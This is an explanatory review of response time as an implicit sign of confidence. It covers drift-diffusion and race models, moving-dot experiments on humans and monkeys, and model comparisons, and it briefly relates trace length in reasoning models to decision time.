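# Response time as an implicit sign of confidence, in people and in language models

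## Decision time, confidence and the drift-diffusion model

Response time is the time from the start of a question or stimulus to the answer. Psychologists have measured it since the nineteenth century, at first to find out how long particular mental operations take. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders subtracted the time people need for a simple reaction from the time they need for a choice, and took the difference as the time spent choosing. People also usually answer faster when they are surer, so response time may indicate how far to trust their answers without asking them how sure they are.

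Response time includes seeing the stimulus and moving the hand as well as deciding. A simple reaction, with nothing to decide, takes about 200 milliseconds. Decision time is the part of response time spent gathering evidence until one option is chosen. Experimenters record response time and infer decision time from it.

Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*, define confidence as the degree of belief, before any feedback, that a decision is correct. Rated confidence is a person's explicit report of that belief, perhaps on a four-point scale or a slider. An implicit confidence signal is a feature of behaviour, such as speed, that predicts whether an answer is right without anyone asking for a rating. It need not involve any feeling of confidence. Implicit signals are useful because infants and animals cannot easily give ratings, and many old experiments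 recorded response times but not confidence ratings.

### Faster answers are usually surer and more accurate

The best estimate of how strongly speed and rated confidence are related comes from a large pool of shared data. *The Confidence Database* (Rahnev, Desender and colleagues, 2020) reports the correlation between each person's confidence ratings and choice times in the 76 datasets that timed the choice and the rating separately. Across 4,089 people, the average correlation was −0.24 (99.9% confidence interval −0.25 to −0.23). The large sample makes this estimate precise, but the correlation is small. For a person at the average, choice time accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. The correlations also vary considerably between people, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If they follow a bell curve, roughly one person in eight shows no relation or a reversed one, though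 some of that spread must be noise from short experiments.

The pattern also appears in tasks closer to everyday life. *How Sure is the Driver* reports a correlation of −0.27 for drivers judging whether a gap in traffic was long enough for a left turn.

*Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) compared how well response time and rated confidence predict whether an answer is right. The study used 16 datasets on perceptual choices, with 536 people in the final analysis. It scored each signal with meta-d′, an index of how well a signal separates a person's own right answers from their wrong ones. Rated confidence averaged 0.95 and response time 0.63, about two-thirds as much. Response time also carried some information that the ratings did not. Combining the two gave 1.08, and in 13 of the 16 datasets response time still helped to predict accuracy after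 the analysis had taken the rating into account.

### One running total and two bounds

Faster answers tend to be more accurate, which needs explaining because people get more questions wrong when they are told to hurry. That effect alone would suggest that slower answers are more accurate.

The drift-diffusion model accounts for both facts. It applies to choices between two options, such as whether a cloud of flickering dots is moving left or right. Evidence arrives moment by moment and is noisy, so the observer keeps a running total instead of relying on a single glimpse. The total starts at zero, and evidence for one option moves it up while evidence for the other moves it down. The observer decides when the total reaches either an upper bound at +a or a lower bound at −a. The bound it reaches determines the choice, and the decision time is how long it takes to get there. Yeung and Summerfield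 (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, note that this procedure gives the fastest possible decisions for a given error rate. The model also reproduces the long tail of slow answers in real response times.

Besides the bound, the model needs a drift rate, v, the average speed at which evidence builds up. Easier questions have higher drift rates. We can set the size of the noise to one, so that after a time t, ignoring the bounds, the total evidence has mean vt and variance t. This doesn't change what the model can predict because, as Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) explain in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, nobody can observe evidence directly, and only the ratios of bound and drift to noise affect the predictions.

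Let +a stand for the right answer and let v be positive. The model then gives two short formulas:

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. Mean response time is the mean decision time plus a constant for seeing and moving.

For example, with the bound at a = 1 and time in seconds, an observer answers a hard question (v = 0.5) correctly 73% of the time, with a mean decision time of 0.92 seconds. The same observer answers an easy question (v = 2) correctly 98% of the time, with a mean of 0.48 seconds. The observer is faster and more accurate on the easy question while using the same bound for both.

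Hurrying lowers the other parameter, the bound a. Doubling the bound to a = 2 raises accuracy on the hard question from 73% to 88% and mean decision time from 0.92 to 3.05 seconds. Accuracy therefore rises with mean decision time when the bound changes, but falls with it when the drift changes. The pattern in a set of response times depends on what varied while they were being collected.

The formulas also imply that mean decision time is good at separating easy questions from hard ones, but poor at separating hard questions from impossible ones. Lowering the drift from 0.5 to zero, where the stimulus contains no evidence, reduces accuracy from 73% to 50% but raises the mean decision time only from 0.92 seconds to 1 second. Doubling the drift from 2 to 4 halves the mean decision time to 0.25 seconds, even though accuracy has less than two percentage points left to gain.

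This tight link between the two curves makes the model testable. The simplest version, where drift is proportional to the strength of the stimulus, predicts that a stimulus strong enough for 75% accuracy will produce a mean response time 91% of the way from the fastest possible to the slowest, whatever the person's bound or sensitivity. Other models of the decision predict different offsets between the curves. Palmer and colleagues measured accuracy and response time together in perceptual experiments, varying both the stimulus and the instructions to be fast or careful, and found that the diffusion model accounted for both measures.

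### When time reveals nothing, and when it does

All of this concerns averages over questions of a given difficulty, but an implicit confidence signal has to work on single answers. Suppose every question has the same drift, v = 0.5, and the bound stays at 1. Noise alone will make some decisions take 0.2 seconds and others 3. In this model, each decision still has the same 73% chance of being right, so a quick answer is no more reliable than a slow one.

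The proof is short, and most of what follows depends on it. For any path the running total might follow, we compare the path's likelihood with drift v to its likelihood with no drift. Over a tiny step in which time advances by dt and the total changes by dx, the ratio of the two is exp(v·dx − v²·dt/2). Multiplying the ratios for all the steps gives exp(vx − v²t/2), where x is the point the path has reached and t is the time it took. The result depends only on x and t, so the path's route to x doesn't matter.

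Now look only at decisions that end at time t. Those that end at the right answer have x = a and get the factor exp(av − v²t/2). Those that end at the wrong answer have x = −a and get exp(−av − v²t/2). Without drift the two bounds would be equally likely at every moment, so the odds of right to wrong are just the ratio of these factors:

odds of being right at time t = exp(2av)

The right-hand side does not contain t, so the odds that an answer is right don't depend on how long the decision took. With a = 1 and v = 0.5, the odds are 2.72 to 1, or 73%, whether the decision took a fifth of a second or ten seconds. (Turning the odds into a probability also gives the accuracy formula above.) Right and wrong answers therefore have exactly the same distribution of decision times.

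Next, mix the questions. Half are hard, with v = 0.5, and half are easy, with v = 2. The observer does not know which is which and uses the same bound for both. To find how common each kind is among decisions that end at time t, add the factors for the two bounds. The sum is 2cosh(av) × exp(−v²t/2), where cosh(z) is the average of exp(z) and exp(−z). Everything else is the same for hard and easy questions and cancels, which leaves

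odds of hard against easy at time t = [cosh(0.5)/cosh(2)] × exp(1.875t)

The 1.875 is half the difference between the squared drifts, (4 − 0.25)/2, and the bracket comes to about 0.30. So among the fastest decisions, easy questions outnumber hard ones by more than three to one. The two are equally common at about 0.64 seconds, and after that the ratio of hard to easy questions grows quickly.

| Decision time (seconds) | Odds of hard against easy | Share of hard questions | Chance of being right |
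|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 30% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 43% | 87% |
| 1 | 1.95 | 66% | 82% |
| 2 | 12.7 | 93% | 75% |

The last column averages the accuracies for hard questions (73%) and easy questions (98%), weighted by the share of each at that response time. Accuracy on each kind of question stays the same over time, but the mix of questions changes. A slow answer is less trustworthy only because it probably belongs to a hard question.

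Hanks, Mazurek and colleagues (2011) make the same argument in *Elapsed Decision Time Affects the Weighting of Prior Probability* for experiments that mix strong and weak stimuli. With a constant bound, the odds of being right don't change with decision time for any single stimulus strength. But weak stimuli account for a larger share of the longer decisions, so accuracy across all strengths falls as decision time increases.

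An observer who already knows how hard each question is therefore learns nothing more from response time about whether an answer is correct. The probability that a two-second answer is correct also depends on the proportion of hard questions and on the bound, so no single conversion from response time to probability works in every setting.

Miyoshi and his co-authors deliberately chose datasets in which difficulty stayed constant within a condition. On the simple model, speed should then have had no predictive value, but it clearly did. The usual fix is to let the drift vary from trial to trial even when the stimulus does not. Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* that for this purpose it makes no difference whether the stimulus gets weaker or the person takes in less from the same stimulus. "Difficulty" in the derivation therefore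 has to mean difficulty for a particular person at a particular moment. Some trials are harder than others in this sense, and slow answers will come disproportionately from the hard ones.

The model can also produce fast errors if the running total does not always start at zero. The total then sometimes starts close to the wrong bound, and a little noise carries it over. Miyoshi and colleagues found in simulations that with enough variation in the starting point, quick answers become less accurate than slow ones.

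### The same evidence at every decision

The drift-diffusion model explains how an observer could use response time to judge the reliability of a person's answer, but it is harder to explain how people judge the reliability of their own answers.

In the drift-diffusion model, the total evidence for the chosen option can't explain differences in confidence, because a decision happens exactly when that total reaches the bound. In the example above, the total is 1 after both a quick decision on an easy question and a slow decision on a hard one. Someone who based their confidence only on that total would give the same rating every time, but real ratings vary widely. Yeung and Summerfield also rule out the proposal that people read off the drift rate, meaning the quality of the evidence, because an observer with direct access to it would have had no need to accumulate samples.

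The basic model also doesn't explain why people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, even when questions are equally hard. It reaches right and wrong answers to the same question with the same amount of evidence for the chosen answer and the same distribution of times, so nothing at the moment of choice can account for the difference in confidence.

One solution is to let the observer use time as well. Calder-Travis and colleagues give the example of a person who gathers 10 units of evidence in one second. That person is probably on an easier trial than someone who needs two seconds for the same 10 units, and so has reason to be more confident. This is the mixed-difficulty argument again, now applied by the observer to their own decision. The observer needs no extra evidence, only some sense of how long the decision took. As the derivation showed, only the final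 total and the elapsed time matter, not the path the total took.

Other models compute confidence without using decision time, from evidence that continues to arrive after the choice. This later evidence tends to push the total further past the bound when the choice was correct and pull it back when the choice was wrong, so confidence is graded and tends to be higher for correct choices. Later evidence does not by itself link confidence with speed. These models can produce that link if drift varies between trials, because a high drift then leads to both a quick choice and a lot of supporting evidence afterwards. A bound that falls during the decision would also produce the link, since late choices would rest on less evidence.

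Race models keep a separate total of evidence for each option, and the first total to reach its bound decides the choice. The winning total is always at the bound, but the losing one can be anywhere below it. If the bound is 10, a choice made at 10 against 2 is a clear win, while one made at 10 against 9 could easily have gone the other way. The gap between the totals, called the balance of evidence, can therefore serve directly as confidence. Slow choices tend to come with small gaps because the losing total has had longer to build up. So a race model can link speed and confidence even when every question is equally hard, which the basic drift-diffusion model cannot. Recordings discussed by Yeung and Summerfield give some physiological support. In the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a region at the front of the brain, the activity of neurons after a choice between odours matched the difference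 between two such totals. However, under common assumptions, tracking the difference in evidence as a single total is a better way to decide. The standard race model also does not fit the details of people's choices and times well, although some variants do.

### Scoring a confidence signal

To compare speed with ratings, or a person with a machine, researchers need a measure that works for seconds, percentages and phrases. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

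Suppose a person gives five answers, and we treat faster answers as more confident. The three right answers take 1, 2 and 4 seconds, and the two wrong answers take 3 and 6. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer is faster in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In the remaining pair, the right answer takes 4 seconds and the wrong one takes 3. AUROC depends only on the order of the times, so measuring them in milliseconds or taking their logarithms would not change it.

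This independence from units is one reason Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, prefer AUROC to measures of calibration, which check whether stated probabilities match actual success rates. The other reason is that a signal can be well calibrated and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A person who claims to be 70% sure of every answer, and gets 70% of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. Decision time is not a probability, so calibration doesn't apply to it, but it can still rank answers usefully.

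AUROC depends on the set of questions as well as the signal, as the two-drift example shows. If all the questions are hard, or all are easy, decision time has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With an equal mix, it rises to about 0.61. This rise comes entirely from the greater variety of questions, since nobody in the example has become better at monitoring their own decisions. Even a perfect label for which questions were hard would reach only about 0.76, because many right answers are to hard questions too.

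### The terms for language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. Trace length is the number of tokens in the trace. Developers typically make a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on large collections of mathematical and scientific problems, or by fine-tuning a language model on another reasoning model's traces.

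Verbalized confidence is a model's statement of how sure it is, and it corresponds to rated confidence in people. Devic and colleagues collected it by asking for a phrase such as "Highly Likely" or a number from 0 to 100. Trace length is the proposed counterpart of decision time. To use it as an implicit sign of confidence, researchers rank answers by trace length and treat the shortest as the most confident, as with the seconds in the example above. They count tokens because the seconds a model takes also depend on the hardware and on how many other people are using the model.

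## Judging moving dots: does decision time itself change confidence?

Strong evidence makes a decision both quick and convincing, so speed and rated confidence would be correlated even in someone with no sense of how long the decision took. To find out whether people use decision time itself to judge their answers, an experimenter has to lengthen some decisions without making them less accurate and see whether confidence falls. Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, did this with people judging the direction of moving dots.

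### One eye movement for the choice and the rating

Each trial showed a small circle of flickering white dots. Some moved together, either up or down, while the rest jumped to random places. Motion strength is the chance that a given dot joins the common movement, and it varied unpredictably between 0% (pure flicker) and 51.2%. Six observers, five of whom did not know the purpose of the study, watched for as long as they liked, then answered by moving their eyes to one of two horizontal bars, above or below the dots. Each bar shaded from red on the left, for a guess, to green on the right, for complete certainty, so a single eye movement gave both the choice and the confidence rating. A sound then indicated whether the choice was right. Each observer completed 1,400 to 3,000 trials.

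In most experiments, people choose first and rate their confidence afterwards, and that delay can change the result. The visual system takes time to pass evidence on, so roughly the last 0.3 seconds of motion come too late to affect the choice. This late evidence can still affect a rating given a moment later. After an error, it mostly counts against the choice, especially when the motion is strong. Fetsch and colleagues simulated this with a running total of evidence that kept changing for 250 milliseconds after it reached the bound. In their simulation, confidence in errors fell as the motion got stronger, purely because of the late evidence.

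A rapid eye movement cannot change course once it has started, so the observers had to use the same evidence for both reports. The main findings held when Kiani and colleagues had observers give the rating after the choice, though the researchers suspect the findings would not hold for briefer decisions. In a later experiment, *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*, monkeys learned to make the same kind of combined report. A model that processes evidence for the choice and the rating in parallel fitted their behaviour well, and the data ruled out a model that processes the two in turn.

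### Slower answers got lower ratings, right or wrong

All six observers were less confident when they took longer, even among trials with the same motion strength. They were also less confident when the motion was weaker, even among trials with the same response time. The relative strength of the two effects differed between observers, with response time mattering more for one and motion strength for another.

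Because the dots are random, trials with the same nominal strength can contain different amounts of motion. The slow trials might simply have had less of it. To check, the experimenters repeated exactly the same sequence of dots on a subset of trials, and confidence still fell with response time. On the other trials, they measured how much motion each display contained and found the same decline at every level. These checks account for variation on the screen but not for variation inside the observer, such as a lapse of attention that weakens the evidence and slows the answer. This is one reason a correlation could not show whether decision time itself changes confidence.

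On weak motion, errors took 13% to 65% longer than correct answers, depending on the observer, and observers rated their confidence in them lower. Among errors, observers were more confident in the faster ones. For five of the six observers, confidence fell with increasing response time about as steeply for errors as for correct answers.

More surprisingly, five of the six observers were surer of their errors when the motion was stronger. Signal detection theory, the standard account of confidence that leaves time out, predicts the reverse. It treats a decision as a comparison between one sample of evidence and a cut-off, and confidence as the sample's distance from the cut-off. When the motion is strong, the few samples that fall on the wrong side land only just past the cut-off, so the errors should feel like near-guesses. But in a model where evidence builds up over time, stronger motion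 shortens wrong decisions as well as right ones. An observer who treats a fast decision as more likely to be right will therefore be surer of errors made on strong motion.

### From two running totals to the odds of being right

This explanation relies on a race model, which keeps one total of the evidence for "up" and another for "down". The totals are negatively correlated because motion that counts for one direction counts against the other, but each also has some noise of its own. Neither total can fall below a lower limit, just as a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero.

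Since the winning total always ends at its bound, only two things vary from trial to trial at the moment of choice: the level of the losing total, L, and the elapsed time, t. For every combination of the two, the model compares how often it arises when the chosen direction is right with how often it arises when the other direction is right:

log odds of being right = log [ Σ p(L, t | chosen direction, C) p(C) / Σ p(L, t | other direction, C) p(C) ]

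The sums run over all the motion strengths C in the experiment, because the observer does not know which one is on the screen. The result is a map that gives the log odds for each combination of time and losing total. Kiani and colleagues propose that people learn this map from experience with right and wrong answers. The map changes smoothly, so they would not need a huge number of trials to learn it.

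A simplified version shows why the map needs both axes. Ignore the lower limit on the totals, and suppose that the motion has just one strength. It pushes one total up at drift rate m and the other down at the same rate. Let ρ be the correlation between their noise and G the gap between the winning and losing totals. The likelihood argument that worked for a single total then gives

log odds of being right = 2mG / (1 − ρ)

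With a single motion strength, the chance of being right depends only on the gap. When strengths are mixed, decision time also matters, because a slow decision probably involved weak motion, and a given gap is weaker evidence of a correct choice when the motion is weak. The table gives the chance of being right for a bound of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, when half the trials have weak motion (m = 0.5) and half have strong motion (m = 2).

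| Losing total at the moment of choice | Choice after 0.5 seconds | Choice after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (wide gap) | 92% | 80% |
| 0 (narrow gap) | 76% | 66% |

An observer who looked only at the gap would be overconfident about slow choices and underconfident about fast ones, while looking only at decision time would miss the difference between a clear win and a close one.

If the correlation were exactly −1, one total would fall by as much as the other rose, so the gap between them would be the same at every choice. The race would then reduce to the basic drift-diffusion model, and time would be the only guide to confidence. The observers' ratings rule this out, since they varied with motion strength even when the response time was the same.

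The model's success is more impressive because the researchers chose its six parameters using response times alone, without looking at which answers were right or how confident people were. The model still predicted each person's accuracy reasonably well (an average R² of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect fit) and got the shape of the confidence curves right for both correct answers and errors. The researchers did have to allow some freedom in converting log odds into a position on the bar, because nobody knows how a given person uses the scale.

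### Adding time without adding net evidence

These findings are correlational. To test for a causal effect, Kiani and colleagues used the fact that evidence for one direction cancels evidence for the other. Five people did the task again, and on half of the trials with the weakest motion (0% or 3.2%), the display replayed roughly the last 160 milliseconds of dots in reverse order. The reversal began between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the start. It should return the running totals of evidence to roughly their earlier values, so that about 360 milliseconds of viewing would add no net evidence. The decision would then continue from there, delayed but otherwise no worse.

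Responses took 223 milliseconds longer on average, with a standard error of 69 milliseconds, and the delay was reliable for four of the five observers. Accuracy at 3.2% motion, which lay between 74% and 81%, showed no detectable change (p = 0.48 across 1,395 trials). But confidence fell, and the drop was statistically reliable in four of the five observers and in the pooled data (p = 10⁻⁷). The drop was largest at 3.2% motion. With no net motion, confidence was already near the bottom of the range observers used and had little room to fall.

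The paper plots the drop in confidence for each observer but does not report its size as a number. The drop is also measured in degrees of gaze position along the bar, which do not translate into a probability. Response time is a better basis for judging its size. The line relating confidence to response time had about the same slope with and without the reversed motion, so confidence fell by roughly as much as it would for any other answer that was slower by the same amount.

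The weak point is the claim that accuracy stayed the same. The experiment could have detected a change of about 4.5 percentage points, so it might have missed a smaller fall, and the plots seem to show one. The researchers therefore used the ordinary trials to estimate how much confidence usually falls when accuracy falls, and applied that estimate to the small change in accuracy they had observed. In four of the five observers, confidence had fallen further than accuracy could explain.

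That result also bears on the view that confidence depends only on the balance of evidence. On that view, slower decisions would lower confidence because they end with a narrower gap, without anyone keeping track of time. At a fixed motion strength, a narrower gap also means a lower chance of being right, as the formula above shows, so accuracy should have fallen to match the drop in confidence.

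### Time, or conflict?

The reversed motion also gave people evidence against the direction they had been leaning towards, and perhaps this conflict made them less sure. Fetsch and colleagues trace the idea to Robert Audley, who suggested in 1960 that confidence depends on the number of contradictory observations on the way to a choice. Reversed motion increases that number as well as the decision time.

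None of the observers reported noticing anything unusual, and the reversals were no bigger than the fluctuations already in the display. This makes a deliberate reaction unlikely, but a conflict that people can't describe could still affect their ratings. Glickman, Moran and Usher (2022), in *Evidence integration and decision confidence are modulated by stimulus consistency*, also found that people give a piece of evidence more weight when it follows evidence for the same option, in both perceptual and numerical choices. Consistency affected confidence as well, and a reversal disrupts consistency. A cleaner test might replace the reversed stretch with an equally long stretch of pure flicker, which would also delay the decision but would not systematically favour either direction.

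The cancellation was only approximate, as Kiani and colleagues acknowledge. Replaying the dots backwards does not undo random brain activity, which keeps accumulating during the reversal and spreads the totals out further.

Even if time is the cue, the experiment does not show how people use it. They might track something correlated with time, such as how fast evidence builds up. Or they might follow a rule of thumb that slow answers are less reliable, which Calder-Travis and colleagues distinguish from optimally combining time and evidence. Model fitting gives some independent support for a direct role of time. *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* cites earlier comparisons in which race models fitted people's choices, response times and confidence ratings better when confidence depended on time.

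The sample was also small and unusual. Most participants had extensive training at judging moving dots, and they were told after every trial whether they had been right, which is ideal for learning what a slow decision implies. Their decisions took a few seconds at most, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the result extends to more complex decisions over longer periods.

### Noisier motion made people faster and surer

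Two years later, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, changed the noise in the motion while keeping its average strength the same. Motion strength stays fixed throughout a trial in an ordinary display, but in their "volatile" displays it was redrawn from a bell curve on every frame, 75 times a second. When the average strength was 12.8%, the underlying motion pointed the wrong way on nearly a third of frames. Recordings from motion-sensitive areas of monkeys' visual cortex confirmed that volatile displays made the neural signal more variable, especially when the motion was weak, but had little effect on the average difference between neurons tuned to opposite directions.

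A drift-diffusion model predicts that when motion is weak, noisier evidence makes people faster and more confident, provided the bound stays fixed. Noise spreads the running total of evidence more quickly, so it reaches one of the bounds sooner. With no drift at all, the mean decision time is the square of the bound divided by the variance of the noise, so 25% more variance shortens the average decision by 20%. The total also gets further from zero in a given time. Such large, early excursions normally occur when the motion is strong, so observers who don't realise that the noise has changed will be too confident.

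The results matched these predictions. When three people and a monkey could respond whenever they liked, all four answered faster on volatile trials, mainly when the motion was weak. No individual showed a reliable change in accuracy, but pooling these data with those from the confidence tasks revealed a small drop.

A second monkey's bets provided a measure of its confidence. On half the trials, after the motion ended, it could take a certain reward, about 55% of the juice for a right answer, instead of reporting the direction. It turned down this safe option more often after volatile motion, although its accuracy was hardly any different. The three people rated their confidence in a separate task, and they too were more confident after volatile motion, again mostly when the motion was weak.

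The brain could in principle have corrected for the noise, because a statistical classifier given the motion in each display could distinguish volatile trials from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.9. But the monkey behaved as though it did not know which kind of display it was watching. When Zylberberg and colleagues modeled its bets, a single map from evidence to confidence fit much better than a separate map for each kind of display.

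This study is much weaker evidence that time is a separate cue than the reversed-motion test is. In the human confidence task every display lasted 200 milliseconds, and adding a bound to the model did not improve its fit, so in the model people used the whole display every time. Elapsed time was therefore constant and can't explain why some ratings were higher than others. The wider scatter of the evidence is enough to explain the difference. Zylberberg and colleagues say their reasoning would apply to any theory in which confidence is the distance of the evidence from neutral, including signal detection theory. They keep time in their model because the model also has to explain response times, and because the same amount of evidence is less reliable when it took longer to gather.

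The volatility results do bear on the conflict explanation, though. Volatile displays contain more motion in the wrong direction than ordinary ones. If contradictory evidence simply lowered confidence, people should have been less confident after seeing them, but they were more confident. The comparison isn't perfect, since these reversals lasted only a frame or two, whereas the reversed stretch in the earlier experiment lasted 160 milliseconds.

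Volatile motion made people faster and more confident but no more accurate, and if anything slightly less accurate. Reversed motion made them slower and less confident, with no detectable change in accuracy. In both cases speed followed how confident people felt, so anyone using it as an implicit signal of how likely they were to be right would have erred in the same direction as their confidence ratings.

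### Elapsed time in the activity of neurons

More recent recordings raise doubts about the losing total's role in the 2014 model. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, reanalysed the activity of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of two monkeys doing the moving-dots task. This area is involved in planning eye movements, and its average activity climbs during a decision much as a running total would. If confidence comes from the losing total, neurons should carry more information about accuracy when their side is losing the race, but these neurons carried more when their side was winning. A simple statistical decoder distinguished right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, using the neurons' activity just before a choice for their side.

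The winning total is supposed to end at the same level every time, and on average it did, but individual neurons differed. Some were more active after strong motion and others after long decisions, and these differences cancelled out across the population. The activity just before the choice separated slow decisions from fast ones with an AUROC of 0.85, so information about elapsed time was available when it would be needed to judge confidence. The monkeys did not report their confidence, so it is unknown whether they used this information. It was easy to extract, however, since two averages per trial predicted accuracy about as well as the whole set of neurons did. One was the average activity of the neurons that were more active after strong motion and fast choices, and the other was the average activity of those that tracked time.

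## Race and diffusion models compared on the same choices, times and ratings

Kiani and colleagues explained their observers' ratings with a race between two totals, plus a map that also took elapsed time into account. Other models explain the same ratings differently, some without using time. To choose between them, researchers fit each model to the same people's choices, response times and ratings and see which fits best.

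### The losing total

Race models usually get confidence from the balance of evidence, which is the winning total minus the losing one. The psychologist Douglas Vickers put forward this idea. Suppose someone is judging which of two lines is longer, the bound is 10, and each total can only grow. If "left" gains 2.5 units per step and "right" gains 1, "left" wins after four steps by 10 to 4, a balance of 6. If "left" gains only 1.25 units per step and "right" still gains 1, "left" wins after eight steps by 10 to 8, a balance of 2.

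The second race was close because the losing total had twice as long to grow. This explanation only works if the totals can't fall, or at least can't fall far below where they started. If they can fall freely, the losing total usually drifts down, and a longer race gives it more time to do so. For two independent totals with a bound of 1 and drift rates of 0.5 and −0.5, the losing total averages −0.37 when the right answer wins after half a second and −1.50 when it wins after two seconds, so the slower win has the wider margin. Whether the balance of evidence makes slow answers less confident therefore depends on how far the totals can fall.

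### Eight models and two tasks

In *Simultaneous modeling of choice, confidence, and response time in visual perception*, Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2022) fitted eight models to data from two experiments. In the first, 16 people judged whether the stripes in a square, called a grating, were horizontal or vertical. A checkerboard replaced the grating after 8 to 133 milliseconds. In the second, 42 people judged whether dots were moving up or down, at five strengths of motion. Nobody was under time pressure, and people gave the choice and the rating together by moving a joystick.

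The two tasks are useful to compare because response time and confidence were related for the moving dots (average rank correlation −0.36) but hardly at all for the gratings (−0.05).

Four of the models were races whose totals could fall freely. The noise in the two totals was either independent or had a correlation of −0.5. Each kind came in two versions, one that based confidence on the balance of evidence alone and one that also used decision time.

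The other four models had a single running total with two bounds. Since that total is always at a bound when the decision happens, they need some other source of confidence:

- The speed-only model makes confidence a decreasing function of decision time.
- The two-stage model, which Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer published in 2010, lets the total take in evidence for a while after the choice. Confidence depends on where the total ends up.
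- The visibility model adds a second total that tracks how easy the stimulus is to see, and bases confidence on that.
- The dynamical weighted evidence and visibility model, or dynWEV, combines later evidence with visibility. It was the researchers' own proposal.

Visibility can be informative without favouring either answer. Someone may notice that a grating stayed on the screen for quite a long time and still not know which way the stripes ran. In dynWEV,

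confidence = w × (evidence for the chosen option) + (1 − w) × (visibility)

where w lies between 0 and 1 and the model reads both totals a fixed time after the decision. With w = 1, it becomes the two-stage model.

Earlier studies had often fitted only part of the data, such as the response times or the averages. Hellmann and colleagues looked for the parameters that made each person's whole set of choices, times and ratings most probable. They then scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

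BIC = −2 × (log likelihood) + k × log N

Here k is the number of parameters and N the number of trials, and a lower score is better. The second term penalizes flexibility. With 1,620 trials per person, as in the grating task, each extra parameter adds about 7.4 points to the score. dynWEV has 23 parameters and the two-stage model has 20, so dynWEV's fit must be better by more than about 22 points for it to get the lower score.

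The dynWEV model fit best, by a wide margin for the gratings and a narrower one for the dots. The table shows how much higher each other model's average BIC was than dynWEV's.

| Model | Gratings | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 256 | 28 |
| Visibility only | 630 | 269 |
| Best race (with a time term) | 892 | 170 |

dynWEV was the best model for all 16 people in the grating task and for 27 of the 42 in the dot task. Ten of the remaining 15 did best with the two-stage model. The extra flexibility does not seem to explain these results. When the researchers simulated data from the two-stage model and from a race with a time term, dynWEV didn't beat the true model on any of the artificial data sets.

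The speed-only model came last for the gratings, 5,783 points behind. It implies that each level of confidence has its own range of decision times, so that response times for different ratings overlap only because the time taken to see and to move varies. Real response times overlap far more than that, so people don't base their confidence on decision time alone.

For the moving dots, the race models without a time term wrongly predicted long decisions at both ends of the confidence scale. We'd expect this if the totals can fall freely, because the possible values of the losing total spread out as the race goes on, so the widest gaps come from long races. With decision time added to the confidence rule, the models correctly predicted the overall pattern of faster answers at higher confidence.

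The two-stage model may have beaten the race models because the races lacked some features, and not because people keep one total of evidence instead of two. The two leading models both included evidence that arrived after the choice, and none of the races did. The races also had no variation in drift between trials with the same stimulus, and they lacked the lower limit on the totals that Kiani and colleagues had included.

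The winning model has no term for decision time. In dynWEV, fast answers are confident ones because a high drift rate produces both.

### Why a slow decision should lower confidence

An ideal observer would still take time into account. This follows from a result in the first derivation above. If the running total is at x after time t, the likelihood of its path with drift v, relative to no drift, is exp(vx − v²t/2).

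Suppose the observer starts with a flat prior, meaning that every drift rate, positive or negative, is equally likely. What they should believe about v is then proportional to this likelihood. Completing the square turns it into exp(−t(v − x/t)²/2) times a factor that doesn't contain v. This is a bell curve over v with its centre at x/t and a variance of 1/t. If x is positive, the observer chooses the positive option, and the choice is right whenever v is above zero. The centre of the curve is x/t ÷ 1/√t = x/√t standard deviations above zero, so

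chance of being right = Φ(x/√t)

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability. Hellmann and colleagues credit Rubén Moreno-Bote with working out this dependence on the square root of time in 2010.

In the drift-diffusion model, the evidence x is always at the bound when the decision happens, so only the time t varies. With a bound of 1, a decision that takes a quarter of a second has a 98% chance of being right. The chance falls to 84% after one second and 69% after four.

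The square root comes from the flat prior, which treats enormous drift rates as no less likely than small ones. Suppose instead that the observer knows the typical size of the drift, v, and believes that it varies around this value with variance s². The total after time t then has a mean of vt or −vt, depending on the right answer, and a variance of t + s²t². Comparing the two bell curves gives

log odds of being right = 2vx / (1 + s²t)

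The penalty now grows with time rather than with its square root. If the drift doesn't vary, s is zero and time has no effect, as in the earlier result that speed is uninformative when every question is equally hard. How much an observer should lower their confidence in a slow decision therefore depends on how much they think difficulty varies.

### Adding a time penalty to dynWEV

The researchers behind dynWEV added such a penalty in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*. Their new model, dynaViTE, divides the old confidence variable by a power of time:

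confidence = [w × (evidence for the chosen option) + (1 − w) × (visibility)] / T^λ

T is the total time spent gathering evidence, before and after the choice. With λ = 0, the penalty disappears and the model reduces to dynWEV. With λ = 0.5, the model divides by the square root of T, and with λ = 1, confidence depends on the average evidence per second.

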